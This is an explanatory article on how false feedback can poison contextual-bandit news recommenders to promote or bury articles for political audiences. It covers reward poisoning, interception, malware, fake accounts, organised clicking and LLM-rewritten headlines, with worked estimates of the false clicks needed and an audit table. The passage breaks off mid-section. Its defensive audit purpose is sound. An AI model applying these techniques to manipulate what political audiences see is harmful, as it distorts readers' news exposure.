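# Manipulating contextual bandits in news recommendation to steer which articles political audiences see

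## How a news site learns from clicks which article to show

A news recommender is software that decides which articles a visitor to a news site sees, and in what order. Large publishers need one because they produce more articles than they can display. The New York Times publishes over 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page at once, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). Editors still place the top stories by hand, but many sites use programs to rank much of the rest based on readers' responses, mostly clicks. Some of these programs learn a different ranking for each kind of reader.

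Someone who wanted to show an article to a political audience, or hide it from one, might use people or machines to send the site false feedback. This means clicks, votes, views or missing clicks that don't reflect any real reader's interest and are meant to change the ranking. A political audience here is a group of readers who share a political leaning, whether the site labels them that way or only groups them by habits that go with it. A news recommender's vulnerability to false feedback, and the effect on political audiences, depend heavily on the learning rule, which determines how far one click moves an article, for which readers, and for how long.

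### One visitor, one article, one response

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that uses information about each visitor to pick one option to show, and learns only from the visitor's response to that option. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of slot machines can find out which ones pay only by playing them.

Suppose a site has one free slot on its home page and two articles that could fill it: a report on a tax vote and a new profile of a candidate. The two articles are the arms. A visitor arrives who has mostly read about politics, and that reading history is the context. The site shows the tax report and records a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not, so an article's average reward is its click rate. If the site always showed the article with the highest click rate so far, it would learn nothing about the new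 profile. It therefore also shows articles whose appeal is still uncertain, which is called exploration.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) formulated the problem this way at Yahoo in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. They judged an algorithm by its regret, the reward lost compared with always showing each reader the best article. Their algorithm, LinUCB ("linear upper confidence bound"), is still the usual starting point for explaining how such systems learn, and its arithmetic is simple enough to work through by hand.

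### A round of LinUCB

LinUCB describes each visitor by a list of numbers, $x$. For each article $a$, the site stores a table $A_a$, which it adds to each time it shows the article, and a list $b_a$, which it adds to each time somebody clicks on the article. For a new article, $A_a$ starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and $b_a$ starts as a list of zeros.

1. For every article in the pool, the algorithm estimates how the click rate depends on the visitor's numbers: $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$. This is ridge regression, ordinary line-fitting with a pull towards zero that keeps a handful of clicks from producing a wild estimate. The predicted click rate for this visitor is $x^\top \hat\theta_a$.
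2. It adds an uncertainty bonus, $\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$. The bonus is large when few similar visitors have seen the article and shrinks as more of them see it. The site sets $\alpha$, which controls how much the algorithm explores.
3. It shows the article with the highest sum of prediction and bonus.
4. It records the response $r$ for that article alone: $A_a$ becomes $A_a + x x^\top$, and $b_a$ becomes $b_a + r x$.

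To do this by hand, let there be only two kinds of visitor, politics readers with $x = (1, 0)$ and sport readers with $x = (0, 1)$. For a politics reader the formulas then reduce to school arithmetic. The prediction is the number of clicks from politics readers divided by one plus the number of times they have seen the article. The bonus is $\alpha$ divided by the square root of that same denominator. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two articles might stand like this when the next politics reader arrives:

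| Article | Shown to politics readers | Clicks | Prediction | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax report | 99 | 10 | 10/100 = 0.10 | 0.5/√100 = 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Candidate profile | 24 | 2 | 2/25 = 0.08 | 0.5/√25 = 0.10 | 0.18 |

The profile gets the slot despite its worse record because the site has less evidence about it. If the reader clicks, the profile's prediction rises to 3/26 and its sum to 0.213. If the reader does not click, the sum falls to 0.175. A click thus leaves the sum about 0.038 higher than no click would. For the tax report, which has a longer record, the difference would be about 0.010. One reader's response affects the newer article's sum nearly four times as much because the site has recorded fewer responses to it.

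Nothing changes for sport readers in this small case, since their entries in the table are separate. Yahoo's version separated readers less strictly. It described each visitor by six numbers: degrees of membership in five groups of readers with similar tastes, plus a constant that was the same for everybody. Because of the constant, every click also slightly changed the article's prediction for readers in general. Still, about 85% of visitors belonged more than half to a single group, so a visitor's clicks mostly affected predictions for similar readers. Li and colleagues also tested a "hybrid" version in which articles share some of their coefficients. It learned faster from sparse data, but it has a drawback for defenders, because feedback on one article can shift the predictions for others.

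Deployed news systems also use two other rules. One is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and which *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) credits as the first bandit algorithm. It keeps a range of plausible click rates for each article, draws one value at random from each range and shows the article with the highest draw. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) sets out the simplest version for clicks. Each click adds one to an article's count of successes, each view without a click adds one to its count of failures, and the two counts determine the range.

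Epsilon-greedy shows the article with the highest estimated click rate on most visits and a random article on a small share of them, called epsilon. The random choice ignores past results, so an article that has been shown many times and rarely clicked is as likely to be picked as one published a minute ago.

### Why a mistake can outlast its cause

A bandit receives responses only to the articles it shows. Once it stops showing an article, it gets no more data on that article, so if dropping it was a mistake, the mistake goes uncorrected.

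Suppose the next eight politics readers to see the candidate profile all ignore it. The sum of its click rate and bonus falls to 0.148, just below the tax report's 0.15, so the site shows the tax report instead. Each showing shrinks the tax report's bonus, and after about eleven more showings at its usual click rate, the site shows the profile again. But if the run without a click reaches 34 views, the profile's sum falls below 0.10, the tax report's click rate without any bonus. The site then won't show the profile to politics readers again as long as the tax report keeps that click rate.

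Real readers would rarely produce such a run for a good article. If 12% of politics readers would click on a profile in the long run, enough for it to deserve the slot, the chance of 34 views in a row without a click is about 1 in 77. But the formula doesn't account for why a visitor did not click, and 34 views by visitors who never intended to click would leave the same record.

The three rules differ in how well they can correct a mistakenly low estimate of an article's appeal. Epsilon-greedy keeps showing every article in the pool at random some of the time, so evidence about a wrongly buried article continues to accumulate slowly. Thompson sampling occasionally draws a high value for an article with a poor record, but less often as the record lengthens. LinUCB with a fixed $\alpha$ has no such safeguard. Li and colleagues encountered a mild form of the problem without any attacker when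 they started a confidence-bound algorithm with click predictions from eight-month-old traffic. They found the resulting bias hard to correct because the algorithm explores only according to its own uncertainty estimates.

But real systems also give old clicks less weight, so both false and genuine ones lose influence over time. Onet, a Polish news site, uses only a limited window of recent feedback in its bandit, and The New York Times has tuned a "forgetfulness rate" in one of its own. This may not help in time, because news ages so fast. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) note in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* that most articles at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten receive the largest share of their interactions on the first day after publication. An error that takes a day to correct may therefore last for most of an article's useful life.

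### Where these systems run

The first example, now a historical one, is Yahoo. *Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, described a live system that chose articles from an editors' pool for hundreds of millions of visits a day and drew significantly more clicks than manual selection. The best-known result for a later algorithm, LinUCB, is 12.5% more clicks than a context-free bandit (one that learns a single ranking for everybody), and it comes from a replay of old traffic. For a week in May 2009, Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visitors, which produced about 36 million records. Li and colleagues went through these one by one, kept each visit in which LinUCB would have picked the article the visitor saw, and ignored the others. On a scale where random choice scores 1, LinUCB scored 1.795 and context-free epsilon-greedy scored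 1.596. This replay method is sound if visitors respond independently of one another, an assumption that coordinated false feedback would break. Researchers later used Yahoo data to test poisoned feedback as well.

In that paper, Li and colleagues proposed that the bandit learn from a small share of visits, while all other visitors get the article with the highest current estimated click rate. This design deserves an auditor's attention because clicks from a small share of traffic determine what most visitors see.

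The New York Times is the clearest current case among newspapers. Its data science team wrote in October 2024, in an article republished by Nieman Lab, that it "frequently" uses a contextual bandit on the home page, with reading history or location as possible context. By then, algorithms helped program nearly half of the home page. That figure covers every kind of algorithmic help, so the bandit's share is smaller by an unknown amount. Editors also influence which articles the algorithm can choose from and can overrule its ranking. Algorithmic modules were once confined to the bottom of the page, but one now sits at the top right of the web version, and editors also use them for secondary coverage during major news events.

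In her June 2019 talk *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*, Anna Coenen, a data scientist at the newspaper, described a bandit with a set of linear weights for every article, much like LinUCB, but with Thompson-style random draws instead of the bonus. The site retrained it every 15 minutes. If it still does, false clicks could start to affect the ranking within that time, but the 2024 article does not confirm the interval.

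Onet goes furthest in separating readers. It groups readers with similar habits into segments and runs one bandit per segment, so the site learns a separate ranking for each. In October 2024, Radziszewski and Ociepka reported in *Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning* that segmented Thompson sampling beat the same bandit without segments by 21.6%. They measured this gain with an undisclosed business metric, on recommendations shown below articles to a selected sample of users, so it cannot be compared with Yahoo's 12.5%. Onet also mixes the bandit's scores with those of other models, including one that matches articles by similarity and one that predicts each reader's clicks. The full mixture did better still, at 43.9%. In such a mixture, false clicks fed to the bandit change only part of an article's final score.

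Reports from 2025 and 2026 name several more organisations but give less detail. In March 2025 the European Broadcasting Union held a webinar on bandits at three public broadcasters, NRK in Norway, VRT in Flanders and ZDF in Germany. Kiltz (2025) spoke for ZDF in *Contextual multi-armed bandits*, and Degryse (2025) spoke for VRT in *Multi-armed bandits for recommender optimization*. Persson, Feuerriegel and Kadar (2025), in *Learning From Editorial Decisions*, modelled a leading Swiss newspaper's promotion decisions as a contextual bandit. From six weeks of past decisions, they estimated that learned rules could have added between 0.28 and 1.41 million dollars to annual revenue. The newspaper showed the same promotions to its whole audience. Outside news, the American retailer Target still uses a system based on LinUCB, the 2010 method, to choose recommendation carousels for its product pages,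 as Target's *What If Your Page Layout Could Learn?* explains.

A site can depend on clicks without running a bandit. Aftenposten's editors fix the first four front-page positions and a few others, and an algorithm fills up to 90% of the rest. Before the newspaper personalised the page, half of each article's score came from its recent clicks, a quarter from its click rate, and a quarter from recency combined with a news value set by journalists. The personalised version, which Holzleitner and colleagues tested on about 58,000 subscribers and which then went into production, gives a fifth of the weight to a model of each subscriber's past behaviour. Counting that model, 80% of the score now comes from reader behaviour, up from 75%. This system does not explore as a bandit does, but false clicks can still affect its rankings, so the absence of a bandit does not by itself protect a site.

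### How politics gets in without a political label

These systems need only some context that differs between political camps, most obviously location, and don't need to record how a reader votes. The New York Times bandit that Coenen described learned a separate click rate for each article in each of seven American and six international regions. Her example of its use was the midterm elections, when some races mattered mainly to readers nearby. Digiday's *How publishers are experimenting with more homepage personalization sections* reports that the newspaper also tested a longer package of coverage for visitors from California during Governor Gavin Newsom's recall election. That package was targeted, but Digiday does not say that a bandit was used.

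The link between location and political news is therefore documented. Inferring a reader's political leaning from location is a further step, and the inference is weak at this scale because each of seven US regions holds millions of supporters of both parties. Finer geography would strengthen it. The New York Times' *Personalization* (2023), a help page for readers, lists the location data behind recommendations as ranging from country to metropolitan area, possibly with the zip code. It does not specify which features use the finest level.

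Reading history can also be a poor guide to political leaning. Coenen described a version of the bandit that weighted its predictions by the share of a reader's page views that went to each desk of the newspaper. Heavy reading of the politics desk shows an interest in politics, but not whom the reader supports. The help page also mentions the newsletters a reader subscribes to and the columnists a reader follows. A list of favourite columnists would probably reveal much more about leaning than page views by desk, but whether the home-page bandit uses such lists is undocumented.

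Onet's segments come closest to a political audience. *Trend-responsive User Segmentation Enabling Traceable Publishing Insights* (Misztal-Radecka, Rusiecki and colleagues, 2019) describes how the site first built them. Software sorted the words of its articles into 50 topics, averaged the topics of what each reader had viewed over 14 days, and grouped readers with similar averages into ten segments. Among the topics that stood out in these segments, the researchers listed one set under the heading "Politics", with words such as "PiS" (the party Law and Justice), "Kaczyński" (its leader) and "Tusk" (his long-standing rival).

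This shows an interest in politics but not which side a reader favors, because Kaczyński's opponents read about him too. Onet has since replaced the topic method with Item2Vec, which doesn't analyze the text and instead places articles close together when the same people tend to read them. If supporters of rival parties choose different articles about the same events, this method could put them in different segments without anyone at the site intending it. That is a reasonable guess, but neither Onet paper compares segments with party preference.

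There is evidence that dividing readers into segments helps little with breaking news. In a 30-day test in 2019, Misztal-Radecka and colleagues compared one epsilon-greedy bandit per segment with a single bandit for everyone. In Onet's general section, the segmented version improved on random choice by 44.1%, compared with 28.9% for the single bandit. In the news section the figures were 23.1% and 21.2%, the smallest gap of the six sections. Big stories attract everyone, so learning separate rankings gained little there. The segments are also coarse, with about 13 million profiles divided among ten.

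Onet still calculates each article's reward separately for every segment and every position on the site, so false feedback from profiles in one segment would directly change that segment's ranking but not affect the other nine bandits. The manipulation would reach a political audience only if the segment contained one. A publisher can check this at modest cost by asking a sample of readers in each segment which party they support and comparing the answers across segments.

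## Who could falsify the clicks, and what each could change

The site logs each visit, recording who the reader was, which article the site showed, and whether the reader clicked. People who want to manipulate the bandit differ in how they can change that log. A database engineer could change a real reader's click to a non-click, while someone with a hundred fake accounts could only add new records.

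Suppose an article has 100 views and 10 clicks. The engineer, who can edit records, could halve its click rate by erasing five clicks. The fake accounts, which can only add records, would need 100 more views without a click, for 10 clicks in 200 views. Doubling the rate would take the engineer ten edits and the fake accounts about 13 false clicks. Being limited to adding records therefore makes this article much harder to bury but only slightly harder to promote.

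### Editing stored records

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) uses a news site as its running example. The site collects clicks all day and updates its rankings at night. Before the update, an intruder gets into the back end and changes the recorded rewards, a method called reward poisoning. The intruder wants a target group of readers to see a target article, and the paper's example of such a group is readers from "certain political bases".

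The intruder looks for the smallest changes to the recorded rewards that lift the target article's sum of prediction and bonus above every other article's by some margin $\epsilon$ for a reader in the target group. The size of the changes is measured by $\sum_a \lVert\Delta_a\rVert^2$, where $\Delta_a$ is the list of changes to article $a$'s rewards. Because predictions depend linearly on rewards, standard optimisation software can find these changes.

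Edited rewards change LinUCB's predictions but not its bonuses, which depend only on which readers have seen which articles. If readers like the target group have seen neither the target article nor some rival, both predictions are zero whatever rewards the intruder writes, so the attack fails if the rival's bonus is at least as large as the target's. In the earlier example with separate entries for politics and sport readers, rewriting sport readers' clicks would not change what politics readers see. Where a site's descriptions of readers overlap, an edit aimed at one group can also change the article recommended to others, making the edit harder to hide.

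Ma and colleagues assume the intruder knows the algorithm and all past data and can replace any reward with any number. Arbitrary rewards don't fit a site that records clicks, where a stored reward of 0.37 would be obviously wrong. But Ma and colleagues also point out that a stronger intruder could add or delete records and change the stored contexts.

How long a record can be edited depends on the site. Frequent retraining, such as the 15-minute cycle Coenen described at The New York Times, leaves little time to edit a click before the bandit first learns from it. But if the site refits its model on old records each time, later edits to them can still affect it. Someone who can write to the reward table can probably also change an article's score or the editors' settings, which would be simpler. The defence against this route is therefore mostly ordinary database security, which means giving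 few people write access and keeping a separate log of every change.

### Intercepting traffic

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker positioned between the reader and the website. The attacker sees the context and the chosen article, and can change the reader's response before it reaches the bandit algorithm. In the simplest version, the attacker replaces the reward for every article except the target with random noise around zero. The bandit learns that only the target article attracts clicks and soon shows little else, so the attacker has fewer and fewer rewards to change.

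This interceptor needs to know less than Ma and colleagues' intruder, because the method works against any bandit that would otherwise learn to show the best article. But the interceptor has to stay on every reader's connection all the time, while the intruder needs access to the database for only one night. Garcelon and colleagues concede that the interceptor's attack "may be hardly feasible in practice", since authentication and encryption generally protect the channel.

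That concession still holds. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, stops outsiders from reading or altering what passes between browser and site. Google (2025) reports that the share of page loads in Chrome that use HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and has barely moved since. Chrome now also asks all users for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). The protection needs upkeep. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on an issuer's ECDSA P-256 key, so publishers with such certificates need to replace them before then.

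Encryption protects the traffic only until the publisher, or a company working for it, decrypts it. Anyone who controls the system that does this can do what Garcelon and colleagues describe, for every reader at once. An auditor should therefore ask which outside companies, such as content delivery networks and analytics providers, handle click data in readable form.

An interceptor can also work indirectly, through pages from other sites. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, altered unencrypted pages in transit so that the visitor's browser opened chosen items on a different service, even one that used HTTPS. They built versions for a personal computer, a router and a proxy server, and used the router version only against their own accounts. They found the manipulation feasible and sometimes effective. This interceptor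 can't alter genuine feedback, but the false visits come from real people's browsers, often while those people are logged in. The method depends on unencrypted pages, so Chrome's new warning should give it fewer opportunities than it had in 2019.

### Acting through a reader's device

Malware on a reader's computer gets around the encryption by acting before the browser encrypts anything. Garcelon and colleagues consider an attacker who controls one reader's device and alters the cookies, the small files from which a site may reconstruct reading history. The site then picks an article suited to a different kind of reader. The researchers expect this to be harder to notice than false clicks. They also say that a purchase, unlike a click, isn't easy to fake from an infected device.

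An attacker who falsifies a reader's context cannot make LinUCB show the target article if the site's estimates rule it out as the best choice for every possible reader. The analysis also assumes that the attacker can read all of the algorithm's internal numbers, which malware on a reader's laptop would not provide. One infected device mainly changes what one reader sees, and its effect on other readers depends on that reader's share of the traffic.

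In 2013, *Take This Personally*, by Xing, Meng and colleagues, showed that a false history can steer a live service without any malware. It described "pollution attacks" on YouTube, Amazon and Google search. When a person visited a web page the researchers had prepared, the page added false activity to that person's history on one of these services, which then adjusted its recommendations. On new YouTube accounts, the researchers successfully promoted all 100 channels they tried. On Amazon, they got best-selling products into the recommendations about 78% of the time. One kind of effect on Google search wore off after ten minutes or four searches, but another persisted for 72% of the sites tested after 60 further searches.

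Each false history affected only its owner's recommendations. Xing and colleagues called their attacks fragile because each service could block them fairly easily, for instance by accepting only requests that carried a token the service had issued. Those particular flaws are no longer relevant, but The New York Times and Onet also rely on reading history as context. A reader whose history contains enough false page views could land in another segment and receive that segment's ranking. A publisher can use test profiles to measure how many page views this would take.

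### Fake accounts and bots

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that earlier work unrealistically gave attackers control over the feedback in every round. In their restaurant example, an attacker can register fake customers but cannot keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real ones. Their alternative, fake-data injection, lets the attacker add invented records but not change genuine ones. Each invented record names an article and a reward, which must be one the site could have recorded, and the bandit counts it exactly as it would a real record.

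Zeng and colleagues measure the attacker's effort in two ways. One is the number of false records. The other is a corruption budget, the total amount by which false feedback changes the rewards:

$$C = \sum_s |r_s - \mu_{a_s}|$$

Here $r_s$ is the reward in false record $s$, and $\mu_{a_s}$ is the true average reward of the article in that record. For an article that 10% of readers click, a false click adds 0.9 to the budget and a false non-click adds 0.1, even though each takes one fake visit. The budget is useful for comparing mathematical results, but the number of false records is closer to what an attacker has to pay for and a defender has to find.

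This attacker is stronger than the interceptor in one respect, because Zeng and colleagues allow false feedback on any article at any time, while Garcelon and colleagues' interceptor can change the reward only for the article the site has just shown. Zeng and colleagues' assumption suits restaurant reviews, but it suits a news bandit less well if the site counts a click only when it has shown that visitor the article in that slot. Fake visitors to such a site would have to wait for the target article to appear, which makes a buried article hard to promote. They could still work against a prominent article by ignoring it each time the site showed it to them.

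Zeng and colleagues also study bandits without context, so their results don't directly cover an attack on one political group. The results apply most closely to a design like Onet's, with a separate bandit for each segment. The attacker would then need profiles with false reading histories that lead the site to assign them to the right segment.

The best early evidence that outsiders could add such records to live services is *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017), which tested attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. These services recommended items that the same people tended to view, so the researchers used a single computer to generate false joint views automatically. After three weeks, each of the 20 videos they promoted on YouTube was recommended beside more than 200 other videos on average. The researchers kept the tests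 small and reported them to the companies.

Several features of the services made manipulation harder. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users than to anonymous ones. LinkedIn required such complete personal details that the researchers used five real people's accounts. They did not try to manipulate recommendations based on purchases because buying the items would have cost too much. But none of the five services used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs.

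The services weren't running news bandits, as far as outsiders could tell, and their recommendations took 24 to 48 hours to respond. That delay would help protect a news publisher, because most articles would be past their busiest day before the recommendations changed. A publisher whose bandit updates every few minutes doesn't have this protection.

Yang and colleagues also distinguished attackers by what they knew. The best-informed attackers had the service's internal data, perhaps bought from an insider, who could do damage this way without editing anything. Others could see both the recommendations and the view counts, or only the recommendations. In simulations, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced an attack's effect by about 40%. A news site's public "most read" list and view counters may reveal similar information.

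### Organised readers

A party or campaign group can also ask real supporters to click on an article or ignore one. The supporters use their own accounts and devices, so checks for automation will not stop them. They can add records but not change anyone else's, and the number of supporters limits how many records they can add. In one YouTube test, Xing and colleagues asked volunteers to watch two videos in a row. Fewer than 70 views of each were enough to link the two videos, though the channel was new and had no other audience.

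If supporters' reading histories reflect their politics, their clicks will mostly count in segments full of people who agree with them. A campaign should therefore find it easier to decide what its own side sees than to push an article towards its opponents, who are in other segments. This is an inference from how segmented bandits learn, as none of the main attack studies tested it on a news site.

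False clicks are also hard to define. A supporter who follows a link in a party newsletter and reads the article has a real interest in it, whereas someone who opens it only to raise its rank is supplying false feedback. The click log may look the same in both cases.

### Changing the context or the article instead

An attacker can also corrupt the contexts, the numbers that describe each reader, while every recorded click is genuine. Garcelon and colleagues' interceptor exaggerates these numbers. Suppose a reader with $x = 1$ clicks on an article 10% of the time, but the bandit receives $x = 2$. It will fit a coefficient of about 0.05, since $2 \times 0.05 = 0.10$, and predict 5% when it receives an unaltered $x = 1$. Doing this for every article except the target makes the target look best. A site can reject impossible values, and on Yahoo's system a doubled constant would have stood out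 at once. The attacker in Telikani and Gandomi's *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2026) no longer needs to know the algorithm or see the rewards, because it learns to imitate the bandit by watching contexts and choices. But it still has to intercept and alter each context before the bandit chooses, and Telikani and Gandomi call context poisoning the most difficult attack to carry out.

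Someone who supplies articles can change their text without altering clicks or contexts. In *LANCE*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite titles and abstracts so that news recommenders would rank the articles higher, while keeping the meaning. They tested 300 articles offline on three recommenders that match text to reading history. On the recommender where the method worked best, the average rank improved from about 21,000 to 18,100 out of some 65,000 articles, which would still be too low for most readers to see most of them. They aimed to raise the articles' rank among all users, not within one political group. These recommenders weren't bandits, but a site that combines a bandit with a text-matching model, as Onet does, could be vulnerable through the text-matching model.

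### A table for assessing a site

An assessor can copy the table below and fill in the last column from configuration files, access lists and tests on the publisher's own profiles.

| Route | What it can alter | Articles and readers within reach | What to establish | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider or intruder | Genuine rewards; often also contexts, scores and settings | Any article, any group with relevant records | Who can write to the click log? Does a separate log record every change? | |
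| Interceptor | Rewards and contexts in transit | Any article the site shows; only readers whose traffic passes that point | Do all pages and click reports use HTTPS? Which companies see them decrypted? | |
| Malware or a hostile web page | One reader's context; new clicks in that reader's name | Mainly that reader's own recommendations | Can another website trigger a recorded view? How many views move a profile to another segment? | |
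| Fake accounts and bots | New records only | Articles the site shows them, or any article if it accepts unprompted clicks; segments that accept their profiles | Do anonymous visits count? Must a click match an article the site displayed? | |
| Organised readers | New records only | Mostly the segments they already belong to | How many extra clicks would change the top article in the smallest segment? | |
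| Article supplier | Title and text | The supplier's own articles, all readers | Does any part of the score depend on text? Who can change a headline after publication? | |

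## Estimating how much false feedback promotes an article to one group

The number of false clicks needed to get an article shown to one group of readers depends mainly on how far it trails the leading article and how often the site has already shown it to that group. A case with one group and two articles is small enough to solve exactly.

### One segment, two articles

Suppose a site keeps a separate ranking for one segment and always shows the article with the higher click rate. Readers in the segment have clicked on article A 60 times in 1,000 showings and on article B 40 times in 1,000. Somebody now adds $k$ false clicks on B. The site counts each of them as one showing and one click, so B overtakes A when

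$$\frac{40+k}{1000+k} > 0.06.$$

Multiplying out gives $0.94k > 20$, so $k$ must exceed 21.3, and 22 false clicks are enough.

If the segment has fifty times the traffic, A stands at 3,000 clicks in 50,000 showings and B at 2,000 in 50,000. The click rates are the same as before, but B now needs 1,064 false clicks. In general, if the site has shown B $n$ times and the two click rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the number of false clicks has to exceed

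$$\frac{n\,(p_A-p_B)}{1-p_A}.$$

With A at 6%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Times the segment has seen B | B at 5% | B at 4% | B at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 107 | 213 | 426 |
| 50,000 | 532 | 1,064 | 2,128 |

Small segments are easier to manipulate because there is less feedback from genuine readers to outweigh. But the number of false clicks needed per reader reached hardly changes. Fifty segments of the smaller size would need 1,100 false clicks in total, about as many as the single large one. With separate rankings, however, someone interested in one group no longer has to outweigh the feedback from all the other readers too.

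False clicks are also harder to detect when the record is short. Over 1,000 showings, B's total typically varies by chance by about six clicks either way, so 22 extra clicks would stand out. Over 100 showings, it varies by about two, so three extra clicks would look ordinary.

Only the showings that the bandit still uses affect the estimate. When a site learns only from a recent window of feedback, as Onet does, false clicks stop having an effect sooner, but fewer of them are needed to change its recommendations.

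### Staying in front

Keeping B ahead of A takes more false clicks than overtaking it. Genuine readers click on B 4% of the time, so after about 34 more showings B's average falls back to 6% and A returns to the slot. To keep B there, a manipulator would need about 2.1 false clicks for every 100 genuine showings, roughly the same proportion as 22 in 1,000. Another 10,000 showings would take about 213 more false clicks.

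The example also leaves out exploration. Under LinUCB with $\alpha = 0.5$, B still needs 22 false clicks, because the site has shown both articles equally often and their exploration bonuses nearly cancel. But a site usually shows the weaker article less. Suppose B has 8 clicks in 200 showings, still a 4% click rate. It would need five false clicks to overtake A on click rate alone. With the bonus added, B's score is already 0.0751 against A's 0.0757, and one false click raises it to 0.0797. The site would then show B about 43 times before A's score was higher again. Exploration thus greatly reduces the number of false clicks needed to promote an article briefly, but does little to reduce the number needed for a lasting promotion.

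Under Thompson sampling, false clicks raise B's chance of being shown gradually, with no single tipping point. With the original counts, B would win the random draw on about 2% of visits. Eleven false clicks would raise that to about 17%, and 22 would raise it to just over half. An auditor should therefore measure how the article's share of showings changes, since an article can gain many readers without becoming the one shown most often.

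If the site filters out half of the false clicks, a manipulator has to send twice as many. If it accepts clicks only on articles it has displayed, fake visitors also have to wait for B to appear. A site that picks at random from 20 articles on a tenth of visits shows a trailing article on about one visit in 200.

### The smallest edit to a stored log

Ma and colleagues asked the same question about bandits like LinUCB, where different kinds of readers have overlapping features. Their attacker edits stored rewards to make the bandit rank one article, $a^*$, first for a reader with a particular context, $x^*$, such as a member of the political audience in their news example.

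For each article $a$, let $r_a$ be the list of recorded rewards and $\Delta_a$ the list of changes to it. Let $X_a$ be a table with one row for each visitor who saw the article, containing that visitor's context. The intruder looks for the changes that minimise

$$\sum_a \lVert \Delta_a \rVert^2$$

while satisfying, for every rival article $a \neq a^*$,

$$x^{*\top}\hat\theta_{a^*} + \alpha_{a^*}\sqrt{x^{*\top}A_{a^*}^{-1}x^*} \;\ge\; \epsilon + x^{*\top}\hat\theta_a + \alpha_a\sqrt{x^{*\top}A_a^{-1}x^*},$$

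$$\text{where}\quad \hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1}X_a^\top(r_a+\Delta_a).$$

The left side of the constraint is the target article's prediction plus its bonus, calculated after the edit. The right side is the same sum for a rival article, plus a safety margin $\epsilon$, which Ma and colleagues set to 0.001 in their experiments. Because the objective is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear in the changes, the problem has one best solution.

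Articles A and B have equal bonuses, so B only has to make up 20 clicks. The method minimizes the sum of squared changes by adding slightly more than 0.01 to each of B's 1,000 rewards and subtracting the same amount from each of A's. If the log holds only whole clicks, 21 edits are enough, such as changing 21 of B's non-clicks to clicks. An outsider, who can only add false clicks, would need 22.

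Ma and colleagues ran 100 simulated attacks on a bandit with five articles, ten numbers per context and 1,000 past records. All 100 succeeded, and the median of $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\lVert r\rVert$ was 0.26. This ratio measures the size of the changes relative to the size of the original rewards, not the share of records changed. Ma and colleagues nevertheless took it to mean that the attacker had to manipulate about 26% of the rewards, and the dissertation *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* (Ma, 2021), which includes the study, repeats that interpretation. In the example with A and B, the spread-out edit changes all 2,000 records and has a ratio of about 0.04. Flipping 21 clicks changes only about 1% of the records but has a ratio of 0.46.

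In one simulated attack, where rewards could take any value, the method raised the target article's score from 0.097, the lowest of the five, to 0.605. It also lowered the two highest scores, 0.959 and 0.818, to 0.604. It did not change the other two articles' scores because they were already below that level.

### When no edit can succeed

Ma and colleagues also proved exactly when the intruder must fail. It happens if, for at least one rival article $a$, both of these conditions hold:

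1. $X_{a^*}x^* = 0$ and $X_a x^* = 0$. Nobody who saw the target article or the rival had a context that overlaps with the target reader's.
2. $\alpha_{a^*}\sqrt{x^{*\top}A_{a^*}^{-1}x^*} < \epsilon + \alpha_a\sqrt{x^{*\top}A_a^{-1}x^*}$. The target article's bonus does not beat the rival's by the required margin.

In LinUCB, $A_a$ is the identity matrix plus $X_a^\top X_a$. If $X_a x^* = 0$, then $A_a x^* = x^*$, so $A_a^{-1}x^* = x^*$. The prediction for the target reader becomes $(X_a x^*)^\top(r_a+\Delta_a)$, which is zero whatever rewards the intruder writes. The bonuses then determine the order. If the site uses the same $\alpha$ for every article, the two bonuses are equal and the intruder always fails.

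In every other case, some edit works. If overlapping readers have seen the target article, the intruder can raise that article's prediction as far as necessary. If they have seen only the rival articles, the intruder can lower the rivals' predictions instead.

This offers a publisher little reassurance, because a single showing to an overlapping reader can be enough to break the first condition, and exploration is designed to produce such showings. Ma and colleagues also observe that when there is plenty of past data, an attacker can choose practically any context.

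However, the theorem assumes the intruder can write rewards of any size, and more attacks fail when rewards must be 0 or 1. In the simple LinUCB with separate entries for politics readers and $\alpha = 2$, a rival article that those readers have never seen has a sum of 2. A target article that they have seen $n$ times can reach at most $n/(n+1) + 2/\sqrt{n+1}$, even if the intruder turns every showing into a click. This is below 2 for any $n$ of at least 1, so the site will show the unseen rival first. The protection ends once politics readers have seen the rival a few times.

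### The Yahoo test

Ma and colleagues tested their method on Yahoo's news click log from May 2009. The method needs a fixed set of articles, so they used about three hours of data from the morning of 1 May, when the pool stayed at 20 articles. They trained a bandit on the first 8,000 visits using OFUL, a close relative of LinUCB whose bonus follows from a mathematical guarantee.

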